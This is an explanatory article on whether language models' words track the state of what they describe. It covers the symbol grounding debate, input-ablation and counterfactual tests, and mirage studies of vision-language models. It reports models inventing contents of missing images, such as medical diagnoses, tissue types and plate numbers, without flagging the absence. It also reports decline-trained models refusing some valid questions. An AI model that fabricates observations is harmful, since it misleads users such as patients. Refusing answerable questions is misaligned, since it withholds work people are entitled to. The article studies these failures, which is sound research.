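# Grounding of language models in environment state: how to test whether a model's words track the world it describes

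## What it means for words to track the state of a world

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Much of that text is about something, such as a room in a story, a position in a board game, the contents of a photograph, or the files on a computer. Grounding here means that a model's words depend on the thing they describe. The term comes from an older philosophical dispute over how symbols get their meaning, and experimenters have since turned parts of that dispute into tests. They need tests because a sentence can be true without depending on the thing it describes.

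Suppose nine in ten doors in some world are open, and a model answers every question about a door with "the door is open". The model is right nine times in ten, but only because most doors are open. If someone shut a door and asked about it again, the model would give the same answer.

### Accuracy and dependence

Accuracy measures how often the words match the facts. Dependence concerns what the words would have been had the facts been different. Let W be the model's words and S the state, meaning the facts that hold at a given moment. Let C be the context: the wording of the question, the instructions, and everything else that reaches the model apart from its view of the state. The words depend on the state if there are two states, s and s′, for which

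P(W | C = c, S set to s) ≠ P(W | C = c, S set to s′).

The definition compares probability distributions because a model often picks its words partly at random, so two answers may differ by chance. The phrase "set to" refers to an intervention, in which someone shuts the door and asks the same question. This follows the account of causation that *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) takes from the philosophy of science. On that account, X directly causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or its probability distribution, while all other variables stay fixed. Here, however, the model's view of the door must be free to change, since the state can affect the words only through that view.

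Information theory supplies a measure of how much the words reveal. The mutual information between words and state, in a given context, is

I(W; S | C = c) = Σ P(w, s | c) · log₂ [ P(w, s | c) / (P(w | c) · P(s | c)) ],

where the sum runs over all combinations of words and states. It gives the number of bits that an onlooker who hears the words learns, on average, about the state. For the model that always says "open", the words are equally probable whatever the door is doing, every logarithm is log₂ 1, and the total is zero. A model that looks at the door and reports it without error removes all of the onlooker's uncertainty, which amounts to −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.469 bits. Three further models show how far accuracy and dependence can come apart.

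| Model | Says "open" when the door is open | Says "open" when it is closed | Accuracy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "open" | 100% | 100% | 90% | 0 bits |
| Says "open" at random, nine times in ten | 90% | 90% | 82% | 0 bits |
| Looks, but misreads one door in ten | 90% | 10% | 90% | 0.211 bits |
| Looks and reports correctly | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0.469 bits |
| Looks and reports the opposite | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.469 bits |

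If nine doors in ten are closed, a model that always says "closed" without looking can score as well as one that looks but misreads one door in ten. A model that always reports the opposite of a door's state is always wrong, yet its words depend completely on the door, and anyone who knew its habit could work out the true state from them. Tracking therefore requires more than dependence: the words must change when the state changes, and they must describe the new state correctly.

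Mutual information is a weak definition of tracking because it varies with how common the states are. If half the doors were open, the faultless model would convey a full bit. If every door were open, it would convey nothing, though its answer would still change if someone shut one. We therefore define tracking by comparing the model's answers when the state is set differently, and use mutual information to measure how much the model tracks. The mix of cases in a test matters for the same reason. On a set of doors half open and half closed, the model whose answers don't depend on the doors drops from 90% to 50%.

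### Models, environments and observations

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given "The best pet is a", the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, including "dog" and "cat". Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens that actually came next in a vast body of text more probable. To make a prediction, the model turns the tokens into long lists of numbers and transforms those lists through many layers. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations.

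None of this settles what the activations contain. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe a deflationary view on which a model only matches statistical patterns of words, as a very large table of word counts would. They reject this view because we can infer little from the training objective about how a model meets it. A language model might have something richer, such as a world model, which is an internal representation of the states something can be in and how they change. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, requires such an internal model to track real regularities, connect in a stable way to its target and support reliable predictions. He also warns against confusing whether a model has learned how human language works with whether this gives it a model of the world, since the two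 questions need different evidence.

A model's environment is whatever the model describes or acts on. An observation is the part of the environment's state that reaches the model. The prior is what the model would output without the observation, based only on its training and the wording of the question. In the world of doors, a sensible prior is "open". There are three kinds of environment, which differ in how an experimenter can access the state.

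Some worlds exist only in a text that describes them. For example, a key is in a box, Ana moves it to a drawer, and the reader has to say where the key is. The text fixes the state, so changing one sentence changes the facts. State and observation still differ, because the text may give only a starting position and a series of moves, from which the reader has to work out the result.

Other worlds are presented to the model as an image. The state is then the pictured scene, only part of which the image shows. Kitchens resemble other kitchens, and streets other streets, enough that a model can answer many questions from its prior without the image.

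The third kind is an environment on which the model acts, such as a file system, a database or a game. The model changes the state with commands and observes it through the output of software tools. The state persists whether or not the model checks it, so the experimenter has a record to compare with the model's words. An early system of this kind was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd developed at MIT in 1968. It moved simulated blocks in response to typed instructions and answered questions about where they were. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) points out that SHRDLU's program used explicit rules to tie words such as "red" and "block" to features of the simulated world. Nobody writes such rules into a language model, so it is an open question in each case whether the model's words are tied to its environment in a comparable way.

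### The symbol grounding problem

Even SHRDLU's rules would not have satisfied everyone. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how the symbols in a computer could mean anything except to the people who read them. His target was the view that thinking is the manipulation of symbols by rules. His argument comes to this:

1. A symbol system manipulates tokens by explicit rules that respond only to the tokens' shapes.
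2. People can interpret the tokens systematically, as standing for objects and states of affairs, but the interpretation plays no part in the rules.
3. Inside the system, tokens lead only to other tokens.
4. Tokens cannot get their meaning from other tokens that are themselves meaningless.
5. Therefore the meaning of the tokens is parasitic on the meanings in the interpreters' heads, unless something other than symbols connects them to things.

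The argument depends most on its fourth step, which Harnad supports with a thought experiment. Someone tries to learn Chinese as a second language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary alone, where each definition leads to more unknown characters. This would be very hard, though people who decipher ancient scripts do something like it by drawing on their first language and their experience of the world. Harnad thinks that learning Chinese this way as a first language would be impossible, and that this second case is the closer parallel to a purely symbolic machine.

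Defenders of the symbolic view replied that the system only needs to be connected to the world in the right way. Harnad answered that finding the right way is nearly the whole problem. In his own proposal, a system forms analog copies of its sensory input, learns which features reliably distinguish one category from others, and attaches a name to the category. Once "horse" and "stripes" are grounded this way, "zebra" can be grounded through the description "horse with stripes", and someone who had never seen a zebra could recognise one from that description.

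Language models are neural networks, not symbol systems in Harnad's strict sense, and he proposed that networks learn the sensory categories. But a network that receives only text has no sensory input from which to learn them. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the difficulty remains when lists of numbers replace symbols, and they call this version the vector grounding problem. The argument still has defenders. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) lists symbol grounding among the constraints on general intelligence and holds that a system whose representations connect only to one another does not represent the meanings of its symbols.

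### The octopus argument

The computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (the initials stand for natural language understanding), turned the question from what a system contains to what it could learn. Their argument has three premises:

1. Meaning is a relation M ⊆ E × I between expressions, E, and the communicative intents, I, that people use them to convey, and these intents are about something outside language.
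2. The training data of a language model consist of form alone, that is, of the observable marks or bytes.
3. Form alone does not carry enough signal to recover the relation M.

A system trained only on form therefore cannot learn meaning. The definition counts even bank accounts, computer file systems and imaginary worlds as outside language.

A story supports the premise about form. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages by telegraph. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns of their messages, then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well because it needs little beyond coherence. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus has never encountered a coconut or a rope, so it can only repeat something B said on similar occasions, such as praise for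 the idea. A may be satisfied, but only because A supplies the meaning. Finally, a bear attacks and A asks how to make a weapon from sticks, but the octopus has nothing useful to offer.

In another, plainer example from Bender and Koller, a model trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, but without any inputs or outputs, is asked to run a program. They agree that the request is unfair, and this is their point, because the data lacks what the model would need to do the task. They concede that real code includes unit tests, which state what a program should return for a given input, and that a learner that could interpret these tests would have partial grounding.

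Bender and Koller argue that more text would not help the octopus, because people keep forming new intents about a changing world, and it would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This step in their argument is the most open to challenge by evidence, because it assumes that a learner without meaning can only memorise. When they tried the bear attack on the language model GPT-2 in 2019, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" By 2023, Coelho Mollo and Millière observed that models often gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. Those answers are evidence against the prediction that the octopus would fail, but not against Bender and Koller's definition of meaning. Someone who accepts that definition can still say that the octopus doesn't understand meaning and that its lack of understanding has only become harder to detect.

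Current models also don't fit the premise about training data very well. In a later blog post, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière note that models have become more multimodal and more often work inside systems that use tools. Bender and Koller allow that a model could learn meaning from form combined with other kinds of data, to the extent that those data represent what speakers intend.

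### Two replies

One reply to the octopus story is that text contains more information about the world than the story suggests. People write about situations they have met or can imagine, and the way things are limits what they write. In a story, someone who locks the only key in a drawer seldom goes on to unlock that drawer, so a program would predict such stories better if it tracked where the key was. Coelho Mollo and Millière write of the imprint the world has left on language. Sentences tend to report events in the order they happened, and words for similar colours may occur together more often than words for dissimilar ones. If so, the patterns in text partly reflect how the things it describes are related.

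They rightly think that a matching pattern is not enough for reference. Mappings that preserve structure are easy to find between almost any two collections. If someone swapped "left" and "right" in every text ever written, all the relations among the words would survive, and nothing in those relations would show which word went with which side. A more important limit for the tests is that text can teach a model which situations are possible and which are common, but not which one holds now, such as what is behind a particular door after training has ended. Text does give the model a good prior, which can let it describe the current situation correctly without observing it.

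The other reply, from Coelho Mollo and Millière, begins by distinguishing five uses of the word "grounding". Referential grounding connects a representation to the thing in the world it is about. Sensorimotor grounding connects it to sensory or motor representations, relational grounding to other words, and epistemic grounding to a store of knowledge. Communicative grounding is what speakers do to make sure they understand one another. They argue that every kind except referential grounding ties representations to other representations, whose own link to the world still needs explaining. The same objection applies to Harnad's appeal to the senses.

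For referential grounding, they require a representation to meet two conditions. It must stand in a causal relation to its object that carries information about it, as smoke carries information about fire. It must also have a history of learning or selection that gave it the function of carrying that information, because without a function nothing could count as getting the object wrong. They argue that some models trained only on text meet both conditions. The causal link runs through the people who wrote the text, much as most people can refer to enriched uranium without having been near any. The function comes from a later stage of training, in which people rank a model's answers, partly for truthfulness, and the model is rewarded for the answers they prefer. On this view, neither a body nor a camera is necessary or sufficient for grounding. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions,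 does not qualify, because nothing in its training gave it the function of representing the world correctly.

Harnad (2023), in *Vector Grounding*, rejected the argument. He accepts that words can be grounded indirectly, through other words, and reports that about 1,000 directly grounded words would be enough to define the rest of a dictionary. But those 1,000 words need a speaker who can recognise and handle the things they name, which a text-only program cannot do. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind and holds that the problem remains unsolved. By contrast, *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) suggests that meanings may be grounded in other symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière's case looks weakest at the step about human rankings, since people reward what they believe to be true, and a model could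 learn to match their beliefs even where those beliefs are false.

### What experiments can decide

A model can have referential grounding without its words depending on the state of the world, and the reverse. The history that makes "door" refer to doors precedes any question about a particular door, so a model could refer to doors and still call every one of them open. Words might also vary with a state as smoke varies with fire, but Coelho Mollo and Millière would deny that this alone makes the words represent the state. An experiment on dependence measures only the causal relation, so the rest of their account has to be supported by argument.

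Measurement also can't settle whether meaning requires communicative intent, or whether a machine's symbols have meaning in themselves, because two people can agree on every result and still disagree about what to call it. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that models understand anything. But parts of each argument are predictions that could turn out false. Harnad ends his paper with a behavioural test of whether a system can discriminate, identify and describe the things and states of affairs its symbols refer to. Bender and Koller predict that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. The deflationary view implies that a search of the activations should find word statistics but no representation of the state.

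Behaviour alone will not decide them because, as Millière and Buckner stress, two systems can give the same answers by different means. The tests therefore examine a model's inputs and outputs as well as the processing between them. They are designed to answer five questions, which the door example can illustrate.

1. *Do the words need the observation?* Hide the door from the model and ask again. If the answers stay the same, the prior was producing them.
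2. *Do the words change with the facts?* Shut the door and leave everything else alone. A model may need the observation and still fail here, for example by saying "I see no door" when the picture is blank and "open" whenever a door is in view.
3. *Is the state encoded?* Look for a difference in the activations between open and closed doors that a probe, a small classifier trained for the purpose, can read.
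4. *Is the encoding used?* Edit the activations so that they encode a closed door, and see whether the words follow. Millière and Buckner compare unused information to the ripples from block letters thrown into a pond: a good enough instrument might recover the word from them, but the pond does nothing with it.
5. *Is it consistent?* Shut one door once. Open and shut another several times, ending with it shut. If nothing else distinguishes the two doors, the model should give the same answers about both, including answers about what would happen next if someone pushed them.

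## Withholding the observation: does the model say the same without it?

The simplest way to find out whether a model's words need an observation is to take the observation away. Researchers call this input ablation. They have used it mostly on vision-language models, which take images as well as text, and for these it has four steps:

1. Ask the model each question with its image and record the answers.
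2. Ask again without the images, leaving the rest of the prompt as it was.
3. Compare the two answers to each question.
4. Compare the two accuracies over the whole set.

The last two steps can give different impressions. Suppose accuracy is 65% with images and 50% without. The images may have corrected 15 answers in every hundred and changed nothing else, or corrected 40 and spoiled 25. Some answers would also change by chance between two runs of the same prompt, so a careful experimenter repeats each condition.

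The accuracy without images is called a blind baseline. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) recounts that many questions in early visual question answering datasets could be answered from language alone, which inflated the reported accuracies. Goyal and colleagues responded in 2017 with a more balanced dataset, and Agrawal and colleagues in 2018 with test sets whose usual answers differed from those in training. In 2019, Thomason and colleagues argued for the same kind of baseline in navigation, where an agent follows written directions through a building.

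### Descriptions of absent images

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (March 2026) tested how current models respond to questions about a missing image when nobody mentions that it is missing. They wrote 200 questions, ten in each of 20 categories, and called the set Phantom-0. A typical one is "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" They sent each question as text alone. Another model, GPT-5, judged the responses, counting a response as a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed any uncertainty.

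The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini-3-Pro gave the number of a Texas licence plate and reported 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 named kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named heart muscle, and each described the textbook features of the tissue it named. When the experimenters added a commonly used instruction to rely on the visual evidence, the rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most models.

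In a separate experiment, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini-3-Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical image. This time the prompt falsely stated that it had one attachment. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but more answers named diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma. A failed upload could therefore produce an alarming report with nothing in the text to show that the image was missing.

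Phantom-0 questions have no right answer, so the mirage rate measures only whether a model detects that it lacks the information to answer, which newer models often fail to do. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with the right image, a black image, an unrelated image from the same field and one from another field. It reports mirages as a share of all inputs, a quarter of which are valid, so the highest possible rate is 75%. Recalculated as a share of invalid inputs alone, the rates are 76% for Claude Opus 4.8, 92% for Kimi-K3 and 97% for GPT-5.4.

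These rates are probably too high, because the judge looked only for signs of uncertainty. A model that accurately described an unrelated picture could still count as having a mirage. When Miah and colleagues asked the models both to answer and to classify the image as related, unrelated or blank, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted only 15% of the invalid inputs and GPT-5.4 accepted 24%. So these models can often detect the problem, but they seldom report it unless asked.

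### Right answers without images

More surprising is how often models answer correctly without the image. Asadi and colleagues ran four models (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and the 2.5 and 3 versions of Gemini Pro) on six widely used benchmarks, three of them medical, with and without the images or video. They define the mirage score as

mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images × 100%.

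On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks near the top.

To see how far text alone could go, researchers trained a small text-only model, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays with the X-rays removed. On a held-out test from the same benchmark, it beat every leading multimodal model and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Since the model had no images, the wording of the questions and options must contain many clues to the answers. The result is much weaker evidence about radiologists' skill, because they presumably had not practised on 100,000 questions written in the same way.

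The blind score also depends on what the experimenter tells the model. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level questions in 30 subjects, it did worse in 23 subjects, better in five and equally well in two. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model which behaves as though it had an image draws on hidden patterns that it doesn't use when openly guessing. The instruction might also make the model more cautious, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, a benchmark designer who removes guessable questions by asking a model to guess will miss some.

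The prompt in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) tells the model that no image is available, which may make the blind scores too low. A useful further condition also removes the question, leaving only the answer options. If a model beats chance there, the options contain clues to the answers.

### Subtracting chance

The mirage score includes lucky guesses. Suppose a model scores 50% without images and 65% with them on a test with four options per question. Its mirage score is 50 ÷ 65, or 77%. But a model that picked at random would score 25%, and that part of the accuracy requires neither an image nor any knowledge.

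Suppose the model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses evenly on the rest. With c for the chance of a lucky guess, its accuracy is a = k + (1 − k)c, and so k = (a − c) ÷ (1 − c). Dividing the blind value of k by the value with images gives

corrected score = (accuracy without images − c) ÷ (accuracy with images − c).

In the example, this is 25 ÷ 40, or 62.5%. The correction makes sense only if the model beats chance when it has the images.

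*Same Reward, Different Skills* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used this formula to compare two benchmarks. Without the images, a small model kept 0.83 of its accuracy on BLINK and 0.85 on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse. After correction for chance, the shares were 0.27 and 0.66, so most of the model's apparent skill without images on BLINK was luck.

The same correction lowers the figures in the Mirage study. GPT-5.1 correctly answered 829 of the 1,730 MMMU-Pro questions (47.9%) without images, against 76.0% with them. Its mirage score, which is the first accuracy divided by the second, is 63%, but it falls to 45% once chance is subtracted from both accuracies. One of the medical benchmarks consisted of yes-or-no questions, where a model that guessed at random without images and scored 75% with them would have a mirage score of 67%.

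### A guessable question is not an ignored image

Chance correction removes only the accuracy expected from guessing evenly among the answers, and a model that has learned which answers are common can guess better than that. In the earlier example, where nine doors in ten are open, suppose a model correctly reports every door it can see and says "open" when it has no image. It scores 100% with images and 90% without, so its mirage score is 90%, or 80% after correction for a two-way guess, even though its answer depends entirely on the door whenever it has an image.

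A high mirage score therefore shows that the questions can be guessed without the images, but it doesn't show that the model ignores the images it is given. Asadi and colleagues say they do not claim that it does. When the prior and the image agree, a model that uses the image and one that doesn't will give the same answer. Telling the models apart requires cases where the prior and the image disagree, such as a closed door or an edited picture.

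Some benchmarks contain too few questions that depend on the image to test whether a model uses it. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) reports results for six models on 500 questions about parts and wholes. The models scored 67–95% with the images and 66–95% with a uniform gray picture instead. With one of the two prompts, every model did at least as well with the gray picture as with the images. The models may be able to see parts and wholes, but we can't tell from their scores on these questions.

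Asadi and colleagues propose a method, B-Clean, for finding the informative questions in an existing benchmark. They run every model being compared without images, remove each question that at least one model answers correctly, and then test all the models with images on the remaining questions. In the world of doors, B-Clean would leave only closed doors. The model that uses its view would still score 100%, and one that always says "open" would score zero.

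B-Clean removed about three quarters of the questions from each of three benchmarks. The table gives the accuracies, with the blind ones calculated from the published counts. MedXpertQA-MM tests medical knowledge, and MicroVQA concerns microscope images.

| Benchmark and model | Without images | With images | With images, after B-Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro: GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 67.1% |
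| MMMU-Pro: Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 68.2% |
| MMMU-Pro: Gemini-3-Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM: GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 41.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM: Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 39.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM: Gemini-3-Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 52.3% |
| MicroVQA: GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| MicroVQA: Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 22.1% |
| MicroVQA: Gemini-3-Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 23.2% |

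The MMMU-Pro rows are good evidence that these models use images. All three had answered every remaining question wrong without the images, and with them they got 67–73% right, more than guessing among four options could produce. On MicroVQA they did about as well as chance. For Gemini-3-Pro on the two medical sets, the gain from images was slightly larger than blind accuracy, contrary to the study's claim that blind accuracy was always larger.

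B-Clean removes good questions along with bad ones. If three models guessed at random on four-option questions, at least one would be right on 1 − (3/4)³, or 58%, of them, and B-Clean would remove all of those. The MicroVQA figures imply that Gemini-3-Pro, given the images, answered about 661 of the removed questions correctly. It had answered at most 335 of them correctly without the images, so it needed the image to get at least 326 right. B-Clean removed those questions because another model had answered them correctly without the image. Asadi and colleagues accept that the cleaned scores are only relative, and valid only for the models used in the cleaning.

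Other researchers design their questions from the start to be hard to guess. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, collected 522 questions, answered in free form, about what a picture or video implies, such as whether a car would fit between two others. GPT-6-astra passed 53.6% with the pictures and videos and 6.6% without. It passed only four questions on all three blind attempts. Some of the drop may come from the blind prompt listed in the paper, which tells the model not to guess if it lacks information. Even so, the model is clearly using the pictures and videos, since it passes 53.6% of questions that are so hard to guess.

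A blind baseline (a model's score without the images) depends on both the model and the questions. Ye and colleagues found that, without images, Gemma-3 kept about three quarters of its accuracy on ordinary free-form questions and InternVL3-9B kept about half. Both scored zero when asked for the coordinates of a point in a plot.

### Why training permits it

If images help, it seems odd that training would leave a model able to do without them. In October 2026, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, traced this to the usual training objective. Let Q be a question, V its image and A the correct answer. Training lowers the loss

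L = E[−log p(A | Q, V)],

which is small when the model gives the correct answer a high probability. To measure whether a model uses images at all, they define

G = E[ KL( p(· | Q, V) ‖ p(· | Q, V′) ) ],

where V′ is another image drawn independently from those that go with the same question. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when they match. So G is zero exactly when the model's answers do not vary with the image.

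The best possible model that uses images has a loss of H(A | Q, V), the uncertainty that remains about the answer once the question and image are known. The best possible model with G = 0 has a loss of H(A | Q). The difference is

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q),

the mutual information between answer and image, given the question. For the doors, nine in ten of which are open, ignoring the image costs 0.469 bits per question. If 99 in 100 were open it would cost only 0.081 bits. The more predictable the answers, the less a model loses by ignoring images.

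Even if ignoring the image raises the loss only slightly, a model that reached the lowest possible loss would use the image whenever it carried any information. The account therefore has to explain why training stops short of that point. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the language part of the model arrives already well trained, explains most answers early, and leaves little error from which the visual part could learn. This is a hypothesis, but an experiment by Ye and colleagues is consistent with it. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on geometry problems by rewarding correct answers, with every training image replaced by a gray canvas. Its accuracy on tests with real images rose by 12.5 percentage points, about half the gain from training with real images. So a model can earn most training rewards of this kind without learning to see better. The trained model still needed images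 at test, since its accuracy rose by only 1.4 points when the test images were also replaced by gray canvases.

Ahmed and colleagues propose a second, simpler cause of mirages. Ordinary training data contain no missing or mismatched images, so the training loss doesn't depend on how the model handles them. The model may therefore invent an image when it receives none, even if it reads every image it does receive. They suppose that it then answers from the images that usually accompany such a question. People tend to keep and ask about images that show something noteworthy, which would explain the alarming diagnoses.

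They also measured how guessable the questions in ten existing sets are. For 46.1% of the 4,751 questions, at least one of five models answered correctly without the image. Chance greatly inflates this figure. If all five had guessed at random, at least one would have been right on 69.9% of the multiple-choice questions. The observed share was 61.0%, lower partly because models often declined to answer or returned nothing. On open-ended questions, where luck hardly helps, the share was 17.5%.

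The accuracy gained from the image ranged from 0.012 on MedXpertQA-MM to 0.773 on DocVQA, which asks about scanned documents. The medical images still contain useful information, since Gemini-3-Pro gained 40 percentage points from them on MedXpertQA-MM in the Mirage study. It reasoned at length, whereas Ahmed and colleagues used other models and capped most answers at 128 tokens. The gain measures how much information particular models extract from an image, while the training argument concerns how much the image contains.

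### Teaching models to decline

Ahmed and colleagues propose a two-stage remedy. The first stage trains the connection between the visual and language parts to match each question with its own image and not with others. The second shows the model each training question four times: with the right image, a black one, a wrong one from the same field and a wrong one from another field. The model learns to answer when the image is right and to decline in the other three cases.

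They applied the method to ten models, some more than once with different random seeds, for a total of 15 training runs. Before training, the models answered 45–88% of the invalid inputs as if the image supported the question. After training, they did so on 3–18%. The results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four runs, were as follows.

| Input and error | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Black image: answers anyway | 73.9% | 0.4% |
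| Wrong image, another field: answers anyway | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong image, same field: answers anyway | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Right image: declines to answer | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The last row shows the drawback, which is that the model refused between 3.5% and 25% of valid questions across the four runs. One run of another model, InternVL3-8B, refused 44%.

Nearly all the benefit comes from the second stage. The first stage alone raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate from 45% to 73%. On a smaller development set, the second stage alone did as well as both together. The examples also have to include invalid images. A version that taught refusal with unanswerable questions about valid images left the mirage rate at 77%, and one that added only black images stopped the model from answering questions about black images but not about wrong images. This supports the simpler part of the account, that models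 invent images because nothing in training discourages it. It supports the part about G less, because a model can learn to decline without getting better at using the images it has. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 47% of valid questions correctly before training and 46–53% after.

Ye and colleagues tried to improve how a model uses images directly, by training it on questions it could answer only by finding a point in a plot. Accuracy on new and more crowded plots rose from 0.425 to 0.875. Accuracy fell to zero when they replaced the test images with gray canvases, and the model learned essentially nothing when trained on gray canvases.

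### A missing image is itself unusual

Input ablation relies on the assumption that removing the image only removes information. But models usually see questions about pictures together with the pictures, so the answer may change because a question without one is unusual input. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, ran into this problem when trying to label individual answers as grounded or not. If a model invents one answer without the image and gives a different one with it, it may have used the image, or the presence of an image may have led it to invent something else. The researchers marked such cases as ambiguous and left them out.

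An unchanged answer is also ambiguous, as the door example showed. Ben-Levi and colleagues counted an answer as a likely mirage if the model gave it in much the same words with and without the image, which they describe as a rule of thumb. The rule would also flag a model that correctly reads an open door but would have guessed "open" without the image.

Experimenters can make the ablated input less strange by replacing the image instead of removing it. A gray picture, a black picture or random noise keeps the format of the prompt and still gives the model an image to process. Scores with a replacement image can be close to scores with no image. Before any training, the model that Ye and colleagues used scored 17.5% on geometry problems with the images, 9.0% with gray canvases and 6.8% with no image. A blank or noisy picture is also still easy to recognise as a fault, and a model may refuse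 to answer.

A real photograph of something else looks like ordinary input, but it brings facts of its own, so the experimenter has to decide what a good answer would be. If the question is about a tumour and the image shows a healthy lung, a model that describes the healthy lung is reading its input correctly. A judge that sees only the text may call this a mirage. Ahmed and colleagues found that a text-only judge put the mirage rates of their untrained models at 70–98%, while a judge that also had a caption of the image put them at 45–88%. Both judges counted more mirages than human annotators did. People also find these cases hard to judge. Two annotators disagreed on 46 of 140 responses where the model had received a wrong image from the right field, compared with 13 of 140 responses to black images.

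## Changing one fact: do the words change with it?

A counterfactual test changes one fact in the input and leaves everything else as it was, whereas blanking a picture removes every fact in it. Two inputs that differ in only one respect form a minimal pair. The term comes from linguistics, where it describes two words, such as "pat" and "bat", that differ by a single sound.

Suppose a picture shows an open door and a lit lamp, and someone asks whether the door is open. The experimenter makes two edited copies. In the first, the door is shut. In the second, the lamp is off but the door is still open. A model whose words track the door must answer "closed" for the first copy and "open" for the second. If the model called the door open in the original picture, it can then get each copy right or wrong, which gives four possible outcomes.

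| Answer after the door shuts | Answer after the lamp goes out | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| "Closed" | "Open" | The answer tracks the door |
| "Open" | "Open" | The answer comes from the prior, or the model can't see the change |
| "Closed" | "Closed" | The model reacts to any change, perhaps to signs of editing |
| "Open" | "Closed" | The answer depends on the lamp |

If an experimenter only shuts doors, a model that reacts to any edit could look like one that tracks whether the door is open. Scoring also matters. If a pair of one open and one shut door counts only when both answers are right, a model that always says "open" scores zero, and one that guesses at random scores 25% on average.

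### One token for the word, another for the thing

In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch on CHILDES, an archive of conversations with young children. The transcripts include notes on what was happening, such as "takes book from mother". Normally "book" would be the same token in the notes and in speech, and a model could connect the two uses by copying. The researchers instead gave each word two tokens, one for the notes, which stand for the environment, and one for speech. Nothing in the input marked the two tokens as related, so the model had to learn the connection.

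In the test, a note such as "asked for a new book" came before the speech "I love this", and the researchers measured how strongly the model expected the spoken word "book". They then replaced the book in the note with a toy and measured the expectation of "book" again. Their measure was surprisal, −log P, which is high when the model gives a word a low probability. The grounding information gain of a word v is

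G(v) = average over c and u of [ −log P(v | c, u) + log P(v | c, v) ],

where c is the rest of the context, u is another noun in the note, and the v after the bar is the matching noun in the note. If "book" has a probability of 8% after the book and 2% after the toy, the gain is log 4, or about 1.39 with natural logarithms. The researchers averaged over 100 common nouns, each in ten contexts and against 99 other nouns.

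In transformers, the design behind most current language models, the surprisal of the spoken word kept falling during training when the note matched, but soon levelled off at a high value when it didn't. Mamba-2, a newer design, behaved similarly. LSTMs, an older one, showed almost no difference between the two conditions. Wu and colleagues attribute this to LSTMs having no way to look up earlier tokens by content.

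Learning how often the two tokens for a word appear near each other doesn't by itself explain the models' gains later in training. Early on, these counts helped predict which words had large gains, but the relationship weakened later while the gains kept growing. Subtler statistics of the text might still explain the later gains.

A transformer moves information between positions in a text through attention heads. Wu and colleagues looked for heads that carry information from the noun in the note to the position just before the spoken word, where the model predicts that word. They called a head an aggregate head if at least 30% of its saliency, a measure of how much its attention affects the prediction, followed this route. After 20,000 training steps, a 12-layer transformer had about seven such heads per test item, mostly around layers 7 and 8. Switching them off raised surprisal from 4.77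 to 5.62, while switching off the same number of random heads left it at 4.76. With natural logarithms, the rise means the probability of the right word typically fell by more than half. Other heads, in layers 3 and 4, collect information at the noun in the note, and switching those off did no harm.

The experiment shows that the words depend on the environment in the right direction, but not that they are true. "I love this toy" isn't false just because someone asked for a book. Harnad could also object that the notes are tokens too, so tokens still lead only to other tokens. Wu and colleagues accept that this version can be seen as a study of how symbols bind to one another, so they repeated it with photographs, which reached the model through a vision network trained without any text. The gain was smaller but still clear, and aggregate heads again accounted for part of it.

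### Familiar objects with one thing wrong

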